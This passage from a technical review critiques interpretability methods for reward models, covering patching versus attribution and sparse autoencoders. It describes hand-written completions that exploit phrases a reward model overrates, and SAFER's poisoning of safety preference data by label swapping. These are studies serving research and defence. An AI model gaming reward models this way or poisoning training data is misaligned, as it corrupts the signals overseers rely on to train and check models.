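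| Pair | Skywork: correlation (p-value) | ArmoRM: correlation (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |
| Mean of the three | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the caption to these figures, Nadaf counts three negative correlations and two significant ones, but four are negative and three are significant at the 5% level. On the package page, Nadaf describes the correlations as "never positive", which is true of the two means but not of all the individual values.

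Each p-value concerns the 64 components within one pair and doesn't measure how the correlation varies from pair to pair. If Skywork's three pairs were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the mean correlation would run from about −0.73 to +0.21. After the usual correction for six tests, which divides the 0.05 threshold by six, only Skywork's helpfulness pair remains significant. Nadaf acknowledges that the test examines specific examples, but argues that the conclusion is robust because it holds in all six combinations of model and group. Those combinations probably rest on only three pairs of texts, each scored by both models. They are enough to show that attribution can fail to predict patch effects, but not that the two are generally negatively correlated.

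A rank correlation also gives every component the same weight. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the third-largest attribution was only 0.91, so the order of the 61 components with smaller attributions largely determines the coefficient. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves, so a few extreme components can largely determine it instead. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, Pearson's correlation was +0.42 (p = 0.0005), while Spearman's was +0.125. Nadaf attributes the gap to single extreme components.

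The individual components differ more strikingly than the coefficients suggest. These are the leading ones on the Skywork helpfulness pair, in units of the score:

| Rank | By attribution | By patch effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31: 5.60 | MLP, layer 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30: 1.90 | MLP, layer 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP, layer 29: 0.91 | Attention, layer 0: 6.09 |

Nadaf adds that the late MLPs had patch effects near zero and the early components had unremarkable attributions. On the correctness pair, the largest patch effects came from the attention sublayers in layers 11, 9 and 14, at 15.75, 13.94 and 13.03 respectively. ArmoRM showed the same contrast at about 1/300 of the scale.

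Nadaf explains the pattern by redundancy. Parallel paths can compensate when a late MLP is removed, but nothing later in the model can restore what an early layer failed to provide. Either claim, about late components or early ones, could be true without the other.

### Direct and total effects

Attribution measures a component's direct effect, the part of its influence that goes straight into the final sum along w_r, while patching measures its total effect, which also includes the changes the patch causes in later layers.

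A two-layer toy network shows how much attribution and patching can differ. Its hidden state has two entries and starts at (0, 0), with no normalisation. Because w_r is (1, 0), the score is the first entry. Layer 1 uses the second entry to mark whether the answer is preferred, writing (0, 1) for the preferred answer A and (0, −1) for the dispreferred answer B. Layer 2 multiplies the second entry by three and writes the result into the first entry. A ends at (3, 1) with a score of 3, and B ends at (−3, −1) with a score of −3.

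Layer 1 writes nothing along w_r for either answer, so its attribution is 0, and layer 2 accounts for the whole score difference of 6. But if we patch layer 1's verdict on B into the run on A, layer 2 reads −1 and writes −3, and A's score falls from 3 to −3. Layer 1 therefore has a patch effect of 6 despite its attribution of 0. It is normal for an early component to have a large patch effect and a small attribution, even without redundancy.

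In this network, the patch effect of layer 2 equals its attribution, 6. A late component can have a large attribution and no patch effect only if something compensates for the patch. Suppose a third layer acts as a backup. It raises the first entry to 3 if the second entry is positive and the first is below 3. Otherwise it writes nothing, as on the unaltered runs. Patching layer 2's output from B into the run on A makes the state after layer 2 (−3, 1). The backup then adds 6 to the first entry, so the score is still 3 and the patch effect is zero.

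| Component | Attribution difference | Noising effect without backup | Noising effect with backup | Denoising effect with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Layer 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Layer 3 (backup) | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

With the backup in place, the toy reproduces the pattern that Nadaf describes. Layer 2 has no effect in noising but its full effect in denoising, because the second entry is negative in the run on B and the backup stays inactive. The library offers both modes, but Nadaf reports only noising. If redundancy hides the effect of the late MLPs, denoising might reveal it.

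Compensation of this kind occurs in language models, where researchers call it self-repair or the Hydra effect. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, suggest it as a possible reason for negative effects in the last layers of two robot-control models. It is a reasonable explanation for a component with enough layers after it, but not for Skywork's most prominent component, the MLP of layer 31.

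### What the last MLP should have shown

The MLP of layer 31 is the last sublayer to add anything to the residual stream. Let h_A be the final state for the preferred answer, and let m_A and m_B be the vectors that this MLP writes at the last token for the two answers. A noising patch changes the final state to h_A − m_A + m_B. Without normalisation, the score changes by

w_r · h_A − w_r · (h_A − m_A + m_B) = w_r · (m_A − m_B),

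which is exactly the MLP's attribution difference. No attention or MLP sublayer follows that could compensate, so the direct and total effects are the same. On the helpfulness pair, the patch effect should have been about 5.60, close to the third-largest effect of 6.09. Nadaf reports a value near zero.

The final normalisation still follows, so the equality is only approximate. In principle, normalisation could hide the effect altogether. In the worked pair from the account of the lens, A's final state was (14, 2) and its score was 1.4. Replacing A's layer 3 output with B's changes the state to (5, 1) but lowers the score only to 1.39. The patch effect almost vanishes because nearly all of that two-entry state lies along w_r, and dividing by the state's size cancels almost any change in that direction.

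A state with 4,096 entries has far more room for other content. For a small change along w_r, the share that survives the normalisation is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the state and w_r. The highest cosine Nadaf found for any concept direction in Skywork was 0.34. Even if the whole hidden state were aligned that closely, 88% of the change would survive. The patch could also alter the state's size through content perpendicular to w_r, but it would be quite a coincidence if the size shrank by the same percentage as the score, which is what it would take to cancel the effect (ignoring the constant b_r).

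A patch at this position in a Llama model can have an effect. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, patched language models that they had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In the version trained on written safety reasoning, the MLP of layer 31 had the dominant effect, +0.90 on a normalised scale. The task and the training differ from Skywork's, so this result is weak evidence of how large the effect should be in a reward model.

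A near-zero effect therefore needs another cause, most likely the way the library handles answers of different lengths. The hook copies activations by position, from the first token up to the length of the shorter text. Nadaf considers this the right approach for two answers to the same prompt. It is harmless over the prompt, where both runs have the same activations because attention reaches only backwards. In the answers, however, the same position can hold quite different content.

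If the dispreferred answer is shorter, the copying stops before the last token of the preferred one, which is the only position that the reward head reads. The MLP of layer 31 then keeps its own output at that position. Its outputs at earlier positions change, but no later attention sublayer can carry the change to the last token, so the patch effect is exactly zero, whatever the MLP contributes. A patch at layer 30 can reach the last token only through the attention sublayer of layer 31, while a patch at layer 0 can reach it through 31 later attention sublayers. Copying by position would therefore tend to produce large effects in early layers and small ones in late layers, which is the pattern that Nadaf attributes to redundancy.

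If the dispreferred answer is longer, the hook reaches the last token of the preferred answer, but it inserts an output from the middle of the dispreferred one. The attribution compares the outputs at the last token of each answer, so the patch and the attribution use different pairs of vectors. They would use the same pair only if both answers had the same number of tokens.

Another possible cause is that the attributions are for single answers rather than for the difference between the two. The library returns both, and Nadaf says only that components were ranked by size of contribution. The 5.60 may be the last MLP's contribution for the preferred answer alone. If it contributed 5.50 for the dispreferred answer, the difference would be 0.10, and a tiny patch effect would be correct. This would also fit the MLP ranking among the top ten components in nearly every pair, since an output common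 to all answers would rank high every time.

The lens results suggest that this is not the full explanation. They do use differences, and in Skywork the difference between the answers typically reached half its final size only around layer 29. The last few layers must therefore add much of the difference, several units of score on average, so patching them at the last token should have a visible effect.

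Copying by position is thus the better explanation, though this is an inference from Nadaf's description of the hook. It requires the dispreferred answer to be shorter wherever the last MLP's effect vanishes, and Nadaf does not give the lengths. The layer 31 MLP's effect would be easy to check. An effect of exactly zero would indicate that the patch missed the last token, while a small effect equal to the difference between the two contributions would indicate a ranking by undifferenced values.

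### Patches that put the network in an unnatural state

The early-layer effects raise a different doubt because they are too large. A patch that carries over everything that distinguishes the dispreferred answer should lower the score to that answer's score, so the effect should equal the original difference between the two scores. That difference averaged 6.4 for Skywork's helpfulness pairs, but the layer 0 MLP had an effect of 30.31. If the patched pair was typical and the effect was a fall, patching left the preferred answer about 24 points below the dispreferred one. On the correctness pair, the largest effect was 15.75, compared with an average difference of 4.5.

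An effect can exceed the difference if, for instance, other components favour the worse answer and the patched one outweighs them. But here the effect is nearly five times the average difference, and a simpler explanation is that the patch garbled the model's representation of the text. Another pair on the package page contrasts an answer that begins "Quantum computing uses qubits that" with one that begins "Quantum computing is when computers". If each word is treated as one token, the hook would put the layer 0 output for "is" on "uses", for "when" on "qubits" and for "computers" on "that". Each of these positions would then combine the initial vector of one word with the MLP output for another. Such a state never occurs in a reward model's ordinary use, so a very low score for it does little to explain why the model preferred the original answer.

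Researchers call such states off-distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists them among the main risks of patching, along with inserted values that do not fit their new context and multiple circuits that implement the same behaviour.

The reward-lens library includes a check for this problem. For each component it collects activations from ordinary runs and fits a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then measures how far a patched activation a lies from that distribution by the Mahalanobis distance,

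D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

which counts distance in standard deviations and takes correlations between the entries into account. The library flags an activation if D exceeds 2. It calls a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference between the answers, and pernicious otherwise. A reliability score, equal to one minus the share of pernicious patches, summarises the run, and the library warns the user if it falls below 0.7. With 64 components, this takes at least 20 pernicious patches.

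A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, which stays within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, but small deviations add up across many dimensions. For a Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance averages 4,096, so an ordinary activation has a distance of about 64, and hardly any fall outside the range from 62 to 66. Nadaf does not mention rescaling the distance or reducing the number of dimensions first. Unless the code does one of these, the check flags everything, and the label "pernicious" would apply to every component with a substantial effect, including those that do determine the score.

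A corrected threshold would create the opposite problem for noising. The hook inserts a real output of the same component, taken from an ordinary run on the other answer, so the vector is normal by construction when compared with that component's usual outputs. Its combination with a context from a different text is unusual, but the check does not measure this. Applying the distance to the residual stream a few layers after the patch would be more useful. As designed, the check is better suited to zero ablation, where the inserted vector may be one that the component never produces.

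None of this affected the reported correlations, because Nadaf used the plain noising patcher for them. Nadaf also gives no distances or reliability scores, so the largest patch effects could still have come from garbled states.

### Attribution patching, a gradient estimate of the patch

Component attribution is easy to confuse with attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023 as a fast approximation to activation patching. Running one patch after another is slow, since each component requires its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is a component's activation in the run under study and a + δ is the activation that a patch would insert, the estimated change in the score M is

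Δ̂ = ∇_a M · δ,

where ∇_a M is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each entry of a. The backward pass computes this gradient through all the later layers, so the estimate refers to the total effect.

In the two-layer toy model, the final score is three times the value layer 1 writes into the second entry. The gradient is 3 and the swap changes that entry by −2, so attribution patching correctly predicts a change of −6. Component attribution gives 0 for the same layer. Because the two methods can give different results and the six comparisons did not include attribution patching, Nadaf's result is not evidence against it.

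The estimate is exact only if the score responds to the activation in a straight line. Suppose that the score equals a² and a patch lowers a from 3 to 2. The score falls from 9 to 4, a change of −5. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is −6. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series,

½ δᵀ H δ,

where H contains the second derivatives of the score. In the example, H is 2 and δ is −1, so the term is +1 and the corrected estimate is −5, the true value.

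In a real network, the curvature could come from the patched component or from the layers after it. Zhang and Wang found that the later layers contribute most of it. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with only the activation function's curvature gave errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

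Zhang and Wang also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, the language model that Skywork's name and architecture come from. Each error in the table is an average over the five attention heads with the largest true effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Prompts | Attribution patching | With correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 50 | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
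| Continuing with a larger number | 200 | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | 55 | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The five-step version divides the patch into five smaller changes and corrects each one to guard against overshooting. In one small model, Pythia-410M, the single correction raised the error on the name task from 22.3% to 47.5%, while the five-step version lowered it to 18.0%. Neither version helped much with factual recall.

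Zhang and Wang also propose comparing the size of the correction term with that of the original estimate to identify in advance where attribution patching is likely to fail. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

How well the uncorrected estimate works depends strongly on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the written instructions of two robot controllers, using 10,000 recorded steps, and compared attribution patching with activation patching on a subset of layers. The two methods ranked the effects almost identically in GR00T N1.7, with a Spearman correlation of 0.972, but in π0.5 the correlation was only 0.097. The estimates were worst when the altered instruction reversed a direction, such as "left" in place of "right". For several layers,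 the estimates for these instructions were close to zero or slightly positive, while the true effects were clearly negative. Without these instructions, the correlation rose to 0.251, still too low to be useful.

Other proposals change how the estimate is calculated. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, leaves the forward pass alone but modifies the rules for sending the gradient back through activation functions and normalisation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures a few components by activation patching, learns from them how the gradient estimates go wrong, and adjusts the remaining estimates. The paper cautions that accurate effects for single components do not guarantee a faithful account of what happens when several change together.

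Preference pairs would be a hard case for any of these methods. Zhang and Wang changed a single token or swapped names in most of their experiments, and left larger changes of meaning to future work. In a preference pair, the entire answer changes, so δ is large, and a gradient calculated at one end may be a poor guide to the other. Before using attribution patching to survey a reward model, researchers would need to compare it with exact patches on a sample of pairs.

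### A fairer experiment

A better test of attribution would use pairs of answers whose tokens line up. "2+2 equals 4." and "2+2 equals 5." have the same length and differ in one place, so each stored output can be patched into the same position it came from. Researchers could write many such pairs by changing a number, a name or a negation, and could add the RewardBench pairs that already line up. The test would be narrower, because pairs of equal length can't be used to study how a model responds to verbosity, and answers can be bad in ways other than having a single wrong word.

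When two answers differ in length, the patch can match tokens by function. Copying the output at the last token of one answer to the last token of the other guarantees that the patch reaches the reward head's input. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use words that the prompt forbids, takes a similar approach on 250 prompts, recording activations at the position where the model chooses its next word. Patching only the last token would show the last MLP's effect properly but would miss anything a component does earlier in the answer.

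Patching can also be done between two networks on the same text. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) runs a language model and its preference-tuned version on the same sequences and moves the hidden states of one layer at a time between them, so all tokens match automatically. The same comparison would be possible between a reward model and the language model from which it was trained. It would show which layers the reward training changed in a way that matters for the score, which is a somewhat different question from which components distinguish two answers.

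For any set of pairs, each component needs three figures: its attribution difference, its direct effect and its total effect. To get the direct effect, one replaces the component's term in the final sum, keeps the other terms fixed, and applies the normalisation and the head, without running the layers again. Comparing the attribution with the direct effect shows how much error the treatment of normalisation introduces, while comparing the direct and total effects shows what the later layers do.

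Nadaf's explanation can then be tested. If later layers compensate for the late MLPs, the total effect minus the direct effect should have the opposite sign to the direct effect, as it does for layer 2 of the toy with a backup (0 − 6 = −6). For the MLP of layer 31, the direct and total effects must be equal on every pair. Any difference means the code contains an error, which puts the other 63 values in doubt too.

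Controls would help distinguish a lost preference from a garbled text. One check, which *Semantic Gravity Wells* includes, is that inserting a run's own activations leaves the score unchanged. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with two others at the same positions. One takes its activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and the other patches randomly chosen attention heads. For a reward model, the natural counterpart would be to patch from a third answer that is worded differently but scores about the same as the preferred one. If inserting that answer's layer 0 output also moves the score by 30 points, the effect is unrelated to the preference.

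For ArmoRM, the attributions should use each prompt's gated direction instead of the average. The correlations should be calculated separately for each pair and then averaged, with a confidence interval across pairs. If the correlations vary as much as Skywork's three values did, 30 pairs would give a 95% interval of about ±0.07 around the mean. At Nadaf's speed of 30 minutes per pair, 30 pairs from each of the three groups would take 45 hours per model on one GPU.

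## Sparse autoencoders applied to and built into reward models

Attribution and patching treat each sublayer as a unit, but a single MLP writes a vector that can carry many properties of an answer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an additional network that breaks a hidden state into smaller parts, rewriting it as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features and hope that each one corresponds to a property people can name, such as a refusal or an insult.

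### Training the dictionary

The encoder of an SAE takes a hidden state h and computes one number for every dictionary entry, the feature's activation f_i. The decoder multiplies each activation by that entry's vector d_i and adds up the results:

ĥ = b + Σ f_i d_i,

where b is a learned constant vector. During training, the SAE receives hidden states that a model produced on ordinary text, and an optimiser adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. Nobody tells the SAE which properties to look for. People or language models label the features afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate them.

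In work on reward models, the dictionary usually has 8 or 16 times as many vectors as the hidden state has entries. Countless combinations of 16,384 vectors add up to the same state of 2,048 entries, so training also needs a rule that favours combinations with few active features. One rule adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Another, TopK, keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero.

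Sparse autoencoders rest on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network may represent more properties than its hidden state has entries by giving them slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few properties are present at a time. If so, the right way to recover the properties is to write the hidden state as a sum of a few of these directions.

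### From features to the score

Substituting the sum into a linear reward head splits the score into one term per feature:

r = Σ f_i (w_r · d_i) + w_r · b + b_r + w_r · e,

where e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. The factor w_r · d_i is fixed for each feature and gives the change in score per unit of activation. Multiplying it by f_i gives the feature's contribution to the score of one answer.

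As an example, suppose the hidden states have two entries, the reward direction w_r is (2, −1), and there are three features. Both b and b_r are zero.

| Feature | d_i | w_r · d_i | Activation, answer A | Activation, answer B | Contribution, A | Contribution, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Insulting | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
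| Polite | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | | | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |

Answer A scores 6.4 points higher than answer B. Of that difference, 4 points come from A being more correct, 2 from B's insults and 0.4 from politeness. Politeness has little effect on the score because its direction is almost perpendicular to w_r.

Suppose that A's true hidden state is (3.5, 1.0), while the features add up to (3.6, 0.8). The error is only 6% as long as the state, but it changes A's score from 6.0 to 6.4. A 0.4-point error hardly matters when two answers' scores differ by 6.4 points, but it could reverse their order when the scores differ by 0.3. The training objective penalises errors equally in every direction, so a low average error does not guarantee a low error along w_r. Researchers can measure the effect on the score by passing ĥ through the reward head and comparing the result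 with the model's own score.

The formula therefore requires a linear head, a small error along w_r, and an SAE trained on the state that enters the head. In a Llama model, this is the state after the final normalisation. If the SAE is trained on the state before that normalisation, each contribution must be divided by the state's size.

For an SAE at an earlier layer, f_i (w_r · d_i) is only the feature's direct effect. To measure the total effect, researchers subtract f_i d_i from the hidden state, leave the rest unchanged (including the SAE's reconstruction error), run the remaining layers, and record the change in score. This is slow for tens of thousands of features, so researchers often start with attribution patching, which estimates a feature's effect as f_i (g · d_i), where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state at that layer. For the state that enters the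 head, g is w_r and the estimate is exact.

The reward-lens library can train TopK autoencoders and calculate feature contributions against w_r. Nadaf lists this among the library's main tools, but the published results for Skywork and ArmoRM appear to come entirely from its other tools. Evidence about features in reward models comes from other groups, most of which placed their SAEs in the middle layers, where the simple formula for feature contributions does not hold.

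### Early work on small language models

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues began with language models trained by RLHF, rather than with separate reward models, and tested whether a model's activations reflect the reward it was trained on. For comparison, they needed a known reward, so they used a table of words with sentiment values, such as 4 for "happy" and −3 for "sad". The reward for a text was the sum of its words' values, divided by five and limited to between −10 and 10.

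They used versions of Pythia, a family of small open language models, that had 70 to 410 million parameters. First they identified the layers whose weights had changed most during RLHF. For each of these layers they trained two SAEs of different sizes and kept the features that appeared in both, because an SAE can find different features each time it is trained. GPT-4 then described each remaining feature.

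In a second experiment, a sentiment classifier rewarded Pythia-70m for positive completions of film reviews. GPT-4 described 21 of the 50 features examined in the trained model as detecting opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 in the original model. The difference could plausibly be due to chance. Marks and colleagues also doubted the descriptions, because it seemed unlikely that 13 of 50 features in an untuned model would detect opinions about films. All the sample texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 could not tell whether a feature detected negative opinions in general or only negative opinions of films.

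A longer paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* by Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, followed at NeurIPS 2024. It uses four models, the largest being Gemma-2b. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the five MLP layers that RLHF had changed most, then trained a linear probe to predict the reward from the activations of the SAE features.

The probe predicted the correct sign for 76 to 82% of the positive words in the table and 84 to 92% of the negative ones. It was much worse at ranking words by value. The rank correlation between predicted and true values (Kendall's tau) was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, 0.042 for Pythia-70m and 0.023 for GPT-Neo-125m. Only the Pythia-160m correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.014). A tau of 0.093 means that the probe puts two words in the right order about 55% of the time, though Marks and colleagues call this correlation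 high. For GPT-Neo-125m, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, while its value in the table is 2.7.

For a simpler task, Marks and colleagues trained models with DPO to be either helpful and harmless or toxic. The probe then distinguished texts that deserved positive feedback from those that deserved negative feedback with at least 99.8% accuracy. However, the positive and negative texts were rewrites that differed in toxicity, danger or bias, and a language model may well represent such differences before any preference training. Running the same probe on the original model would show how much of the accuracy is due to DPO.

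The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Marks and colleagues set to zero the features that GPT-4 had identified as related to the word-table task. The average reward of 1,000 completions fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, but stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. Zeroing an equal number of unrelated features would show whether these modest drops are specific to the task-related features. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can learn features the model does not use, and that their method does not explain how the features produce the behaviour.

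### Finding phrases that a reward model overrates

In 2024, researchers applied SAEs to an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, based on the language model GPT-J. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the residual stream at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. They selected the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences from a set of about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used attribution patching to narrow each SAE's features to 300 promising ones, and removed these one at a time to measure their exact effects.

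One feature in layer 12 was active on the word "know" in "I don't know". In one pair of answers, removing it raised the preferred answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The dispreferred answer's score did not change, because the feature was not active in that answer. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text, while others raised it for "No problem!" after a "Thank you" and for admitting the user was right.

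The researchers then used these features to write completions by hand. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement that Paris is the capital of France increased its score without improving the answer. Conceding a mistake that nobody had made also increased the score. They combined several such phrases into a single completion that the model greatly overrated. Writing completions this way is a practical test of whether the features predict how the model will score new text.

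The training data explain the rule about web addresses. In 940 pairs, a web address beginning with "https://" occurs only in the dispreferred answer, and in 199 it occurs only in the preferred one. A model that always marks down the answer with the address is therefore right in 83% of these pairs, so training favors the rule even though it penalizes useful links.

Removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the gap between two answers, and some features that looked important, such as those for film titles and famous names, did not lead to successful completions. The SAEs in the later layers were also less accurate and harder to interpret. The researchers did not compare their method with reading high-scoring answers and guessing which phrases raised the score, which might have found the same weaknesses.

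### SAFER and the selection of preference data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to find the preference pairs that matter most for safety. They trained two reward models from Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. Each SAE sits three quarters of the way through its model and has 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. They trained each SAE first on 100 million tokens of general text, then on the reward model's activations at the last token of each sentence in the safety data, because they expected that token to summarise the sentence.

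To decide which features concern safety, they added up each feature's activations over all preferred answers (h⁺) and all dispreferred ones (h⁻), and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rarely active features from ranking high. With C = 500, a feature with totals of 800 and 200 has an s of 0.4, while one with totals of 8 and 2 has an s of 0.01. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranking features for safety relevance from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that received a 5.

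Shi and colleagues use these 32 features to give every pair a safety score. For each answer, they add the activations of the features with positive s, subtract the activations of those with negative s, and divide by the answer's length in tokens. The pair's score is the preferred answer's result minus the dispreferred answer's.

Shi and colleagues poisoned preference data by swapping the labels of the pairs with the highest safety scores. They trained new reward models on the altered data and tested them on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. For comparison, they also swapped the labels of random pairs and of the pairs with the largest difference in reward. For the smaller model, they also tried selecting pairs with a ranking by GPT-4o-mini.

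| How the pairs were selected | 1B: safety, 0.5% swapped | 1B: safety, 5% swapped | 1B: chat, 5% swapped | 3B: safety, 0.5% swapped | 3B: safety, 5% swapped | 3B: chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest reward difference | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
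| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3 | 91.9 | 76.8 | – | – | – |
| SAFER | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping 0.5% of the labels, or about 510 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points. Swapping 5% lowered safety by about 20 points in both models without lowering chat scores. Selecting pairs by reward difference also damaged safety, but it severely damaged chat performance too. The effect persisted when Shi and colleagues varied the layer, the number of features, the dictionary size and the sparsity in the smaller model, with safety at 5% falling to between 63 and 80 each time. GPT-4o-mini's failure is surprising, but it may have given many pairs the same rating, which would make the choice among them nearly random.

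Shi and colleagues also cleaned the data by removing the pairs with the lowest safety scores, assuming that many were mislabelled. They tried removing 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10% of it. The smaller model's safety score rose from 92.3 to between 93.1 and 94.2, and the larger model's from 94.9 to between 95.4 and 96.5. Removing pairs at random gave scores of 91.2 to 93.0 for the smaller model and 94.1 to 94.7 for the larger.

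These gains are consistent but small. At best, the smaller model gets 14 more of the 740 pairs right, and the larger model gets 12 more. Random removal alone made the smaller model's score vary by nearly 2 points. The smaller model's safety score after removing 8% is given as 93.4 in one table and 92.9 in another. Several training runs per setting would show how much of the gain is real.

Correctly labelled pairs can also get low scores. One pair with a negative score has the prompt "How can I poison the atmosphere in a story?" The preferred answer gives writing advice, and the dispreferred one refuses because it misreads the question as being about actual poisoning. The label is right, and removing the pair would remove a useful example of a needless refusal. Another low-scoring pair looks mislabelled, since its preferred answer helps the user misuse someone's personal information. A separate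 test on harmless prompts that sound dangerous would show whether cleaning makes the reward model favour refusals too much.

The experiments provide strong evidence that the features can identify influential safety data, but less evidence about how the original reward model computes its scores. The feature ranking uses the dataset's labels and the activations, but not w_r or the score, so it could select a feature that the reward head doesn't use. Activations from an ordinary language model might have worked equally well.

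Shi and colleagues began to address this gap by intervening on feature 3389, which GPT-4o linked to refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. Multiplying the feature's activation by five raised the scores of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The increase in the safety pairs shows that later layers respond to the feature. The small change in the chat pairs mostly shows that the feature is inactive in chat, because multiplying an activation of zero has no effect. Scaling other features that are active in the safety answers would show whether an increase of 1.04 is unusual.

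### SARM: an autoencoder inside the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the SAE part of the reward model itself. Their design, SARM, cuts a language model off at an intermediate layer, passes the last token's hidden state through an SAE encoder, and applies a linear head to the activations:

r = Σ f_i w_i.

The head has one learned weight w_i per feature, and the score is exactly the sum of the weighted feature activations. There is no decoder, so there is no reconstruction error, whereas a dictionary added to a finished reward model only approximates the score.

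Training has two stages. In the first, Zhang and colleagues train an SAE on a language model's hidden states, using the last token of each of 50 million text sequences, which total about a billion tokens. The dictionary is 16 times as large as the hidden state. For Llama 3 8B, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. In the second stage, they attach the encoder halfway through the language model, discard the later layers and train the result on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They freeze the encoder but train the head and the layers below the encoder.

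Like ArmoRM, SARM splits the score into parts, but it needs only preference pairs, not separate ratings. The drawback is that nobody defines SARM's parts in advance.

| Model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | not published | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
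| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |
| SARM-2B | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. SARM-4B beat every other model in their comparison, with little more than half the parameters of the Skywork model. Over two thirds of its lead over Skywork comes from questions with several correct answers, where it scored 79.6 and Skywork scored 71.7. It did slightly worse than Skywork on factuality and safety. The comparison leaves out the strongest scalar model that Malik and colleagues tested, which scored more than 10 points higher.

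To find out whether the SAE's pre-training helps, Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the score dropped to 68.4. Training the SAE on all tokens instead of the last ones gave 71.5. They did not compare their model with an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer and trained on the same pairs, with a plain linear head on the hidden state. That comparison would show how much the sparse features themselves raise or lower the score.

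The choice of layer matters more than the SAE's settings. In an extended version of the paper, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) placed the encoder at different depths of a 3-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. The benchmark score was 36.2 at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14, 64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at the last layer. Varying the dictionary size from 8 to 32 times that of the hidden state, or the number of active features from 48 to 240, changed the score by less than 2 points.

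### Changing a preference through one weight

A user of SARM can change what the model rewards without retraining it. Multiplying the weight of feature i by a constant c changes an answer's score by

(c − 1) · w_i · f_i,

so answers in which the feature is inactive keep their scores. If a feature contributes 0.5 points to an answer, doubling its weight adds another 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with safety by taking the feature that best distinguished preferred from dispreferred answers in the safety part of RM-Bench, multiplying its weight by a constant and rescoring the answers in RewardBench 2. The scores of preferred answers to safety prompts rose visibly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. They show both results as graphs and give no average shift.

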